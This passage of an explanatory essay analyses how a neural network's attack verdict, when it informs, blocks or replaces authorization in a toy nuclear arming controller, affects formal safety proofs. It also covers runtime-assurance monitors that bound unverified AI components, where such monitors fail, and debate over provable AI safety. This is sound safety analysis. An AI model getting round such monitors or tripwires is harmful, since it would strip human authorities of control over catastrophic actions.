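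Engineers cannot check a design against the phrase "human in the loop" because it does not specify what the human must be able to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn human launch authority from a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

### Adding a verdict to the toy controller

Suppose a network reads the early-warning sensors and outputs either "attack" or "no attack". Each input to the toy controller now comes with the network's current output. The search treats that output as nondeterministic and tries both values at every step, so the proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. With four reachable states, four inputs and two network outputs, there are 32 combinations to check.

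The verdict could have three roles:

- **It informs.** The verdict appears on a screen, and the controller ignores it.
- **It blocks.** Consent in Enabled leads to Armed only if the verdict is "attack". Otherwise nothing changes.
- **It substitutes.** Any input that arrives in Safe with the verdict "attack" has the effect of a good code.

Blocking changes one of the 32 combinations and substituting changes three. The table shows the effect on four requirements from the earlier sections:

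| Requirement | Informs | Blocks | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit is 1 whenever the mode is Armed | holds | holds | holds |
| The controller arms only after a good code | holds | holds | fails |
| The controller enters Armed only on consent | holds | holds | holds |
| Consent in Enabled always leads to Armed | holds | fails | holds |

### A verdict that only informs people

If the controller ignores the network's verdict, and the network has no other route to the controller, the controller's transitions are unchanged and the proof still holds. Kimball recommends that AI for early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority, which inspectors can check by tracing the wires. They would also need to check who or what can send codes. If software that uses the network's verdict could send a valid code by itself, the controller would still meet every requirement in the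 table, even though no person had authorized anything.

The proof guarantees that the controller does not arm without a valid code, but it does not cover people's reasons for sending the code. Even an accurate network can mislead the people who send it. Suppose an attack is under way in one of every million checks, and the network detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. A million checks will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. An officer who knows only that the network is "99.9% accurate" could believe that an alarm is almost certainly real, when the chance is about one in 1,000.

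*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists misplaced trust in AI, loss of skill and shorter decision times among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk, but also says it could give leaders more time to decide. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the hope that a human in the loop will act like Petrov with a reported case from the war with Iran, in which AI gave the US military false intelligence. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt Oko's satellite warning and could compare it with ground radar. If a single network had already combined the satellite and radar data, an officer in his position might have had nothing independent to check.

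### A verdict that can only block arming

If the network can only prevent the controller from arming, every invariant survives, however bad the network is. The proof is short:

1. The original controller and the one with the blocking rule start in the same state, Safe/0.
2. Suppose that after some number of steps the new controller is in a state that the original can also reach.
3. At the next step, it either makes a transition that the original could make from that state, or is blocked and stays where it is. In both cases it is again in a state that the original can reach.
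4. By induction, the new controller never reaches a state that the original cannot. A condition that is true in every reachable state of the original is therefore true in every reachable state of the new one.

This argument does not depend on how the network works, so it holds even if the network has a trillion weights, an enemy has sabotaged it, or a coin toss replaces it.

The argument requires that blocking do nothing else. Suppose a designer also wants "no attack" to cancel the authorization, and makes it set the bit to 0 but forgets to make it change the mode. The controller is then in Enabled/0, and consent with the verdict "attack" takes it to Armed/0, the forbidden state. This is the planted fault from the first search, with the network's verdict in place of a reset. Engineers can find such mistakes by running the search again with the verdict included.

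Blocking can still make the weapon fail when it is properly ordered to work. The proof above covers only which states are reachable, so it does not cover the requirement that consent in Enabled always lead to Armed, which is a safety property about which state comes next. That requirement is violated when a good code is followed by consent and the verdict is "no attack".

The weaker check that Armed is reachable would not expose the problem. The search lets the verdict take either value, so it finds a path where the verdict is "attack" and reports that the controller can arm, even though the real network might output "no attack" every time. Letting an input take any value is cautious for "never" requirements, but it can make a check that something is possible pass when the real system cannot do it.

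If the network missed 5% of real attacks, it alone would cause five times as many failures as the relaxed reliability goal of the 1950s allows for the whole weapon. If 100 weapons each have an independent 1% chance of mechanical failure, about one will fail, but if all 100 rely on the same network output, a single error stops them all. An adversary who learned how to cause that error could disable the whole force, and use control is supposed to prevent such denial of authorized use. Even if the network correctly detected no attack, it could block a lawful order, because US policy does not limit nuclear use to answering an attack.

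### A verdict that replaces authorization

In the third arrangement, a person can arm the controller without a code by consenting twice. If the verdict is "attack" at the first consent, the controller moves from Safe to Enabled and sets the bit to 1, and the second consent moves it to Armed. The code requirement therefore fails. The bit requirement still holds, as it did for the faulty controller that accepted bad codes, so an engineer who checked only the bit requirement would miss the problem.

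The engineer could reword the code requirement to permit arming after "a good code or a verdict of attack". The search would then find no violations, but the protection would be only as reliable as the network's verdicts.

Suppose the network replaces both the code and consent and produces a verdict once a minute for 30 years, or about 16 million verdicts. If the lifetime limit of one in a billion for accidental detonation applied, the chance of a false "attack" would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ per verdict. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ independent tests without an error.

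### "Never arm unless the attack is real"

With such a network, people want a requirement like "never arm unless the attack is real". No formula over the controller's inputs can express it, for the same reason that none can distinguish a thief from an authorized crew. If the network outputs "attack" and a crew enters a valid code and consents, the controller receives the same inputs whether missiles are on their way or the satellites have only detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

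Adding the network's verdict as an input makes it possible to write the requirement "never arm unless the verdict is 'attack'", which the blocking controller satisfies. This requirement implies the original one only if the network never outputs "attack" without a real attack. That is a claim about the world, so it has to come from statistics, which depend on a dataset.

If every input sequence that arms the controller could also occur without an attack, only a controller that never arms can be guaranteed not to arm when there is no attack.

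### Runtime assurance

Blocking resembles an established technique called runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component limits what a complicated, unverified one can do. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) illustrates this with two sorting programs, one fast but hard to verify and the other slow but verified. The fast program runs first and can move items only by calling a small verified routine that reorders them, so it cannot lose or change any. The slow program then processes the result, finishing in a single pass if the list is already in order and sorting it if not. The list ends up sorted whatever errors the fast program contains.

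When an unverified component controls a moving machine, engineers need to set a boundary at which a backup takes over. Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 8 meters of the center line. The aircraft can drift sideways by at most 1 meter per second, a monitor checks its position every half second, and a simple backup controller needs up to 2 meters to stop the drift. The monitor has to switch to the backup at 5.5 meters, because the aircraft may drift half a meter before the next check and another 2 meters before the backup stops it.

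This works only if three things are true:

- The monitor can measure which side of the boundary the system is on.
- The backup is safe from anywhere inside the boundary.
- The monitor's information does not come from the component it is checking. If the steering network also supplied the position, an error could mislead both.

Use-control logic meets these conditions for the "never" requirement. The boundary depends on whether a good code has arrived since the last reset, which the controller can determine from its own inputs, and the backup is to stay unarmed. Kimball's proposal for automated "tripwires" that stop any action leading to nuclear use without human approval has the same form. The "always" requirement has no such backup, because staying unarmed is the failure.

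Nor can a monitor check the verdict, since any program that could tell whether an attack is real could replace the network.

### Can proof extend to AI in general?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for proving much broader claims about AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can include uncertainty, and the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. They consider such guarantees necessary for powerful AI because testing cannot rule out rare or deliberate failures.

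Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Biology and much other science lack a complete set of rules to reason from, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson therefore expects strong guarantees only for rough approximations of the world, not for the AI threats that worry people most.

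Supporters can reply that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it includes everything that might happen. The nondeterministic verdict does this, and the blocking proof shows how much can follow from assuming nothing about a component. But a world model that allows everything also allows disaster, so it has to rule some outcomes out. Dickson's question is then how anyone knows that those outcomes won't happen in the real world.

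Designers of use control have an unusually good answer to the objection that a model may not match the world, because they can build part of the world to match the model. A stronglink, for example, turns every physical signal into one of three symbols. Nobody can constrain an adversary's missiles or intentions this way, so the objection is much stronger for a system that judges attacks. The framework seems most promising where engineers control the boundary between the AI and what it can affect.

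### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks. In November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, that an internal version of its model Claude had found. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are checked in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq.

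AI can help engineers verify larger systems. Finding a condition that every transition preserves is often the hardest part of a proof, and an AI can propose thousands of candidates. The AI doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof, so a bad suggestion wastes only computing time.

A proof assistant cannot determine whether the statement it has checked is the one that matters. After Anthropic's announcement, a panel of cryptographers had to assess what the main result meant for the encryption standards the US government has adopted. The panel concluded that the result does not break those standards.

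An AI can also help write specifications, for example by suggesting that the toy controller should arm only on consent. Someone still has to decide whether a suggestion is what the designers want, and an AI cannot suggest a formula for "the attack is real" because no formula over the controller's inputs expresses it. Even a flawless proof written by an AI would not help if the formula did not match the requirement, as in Mahmood's slides.
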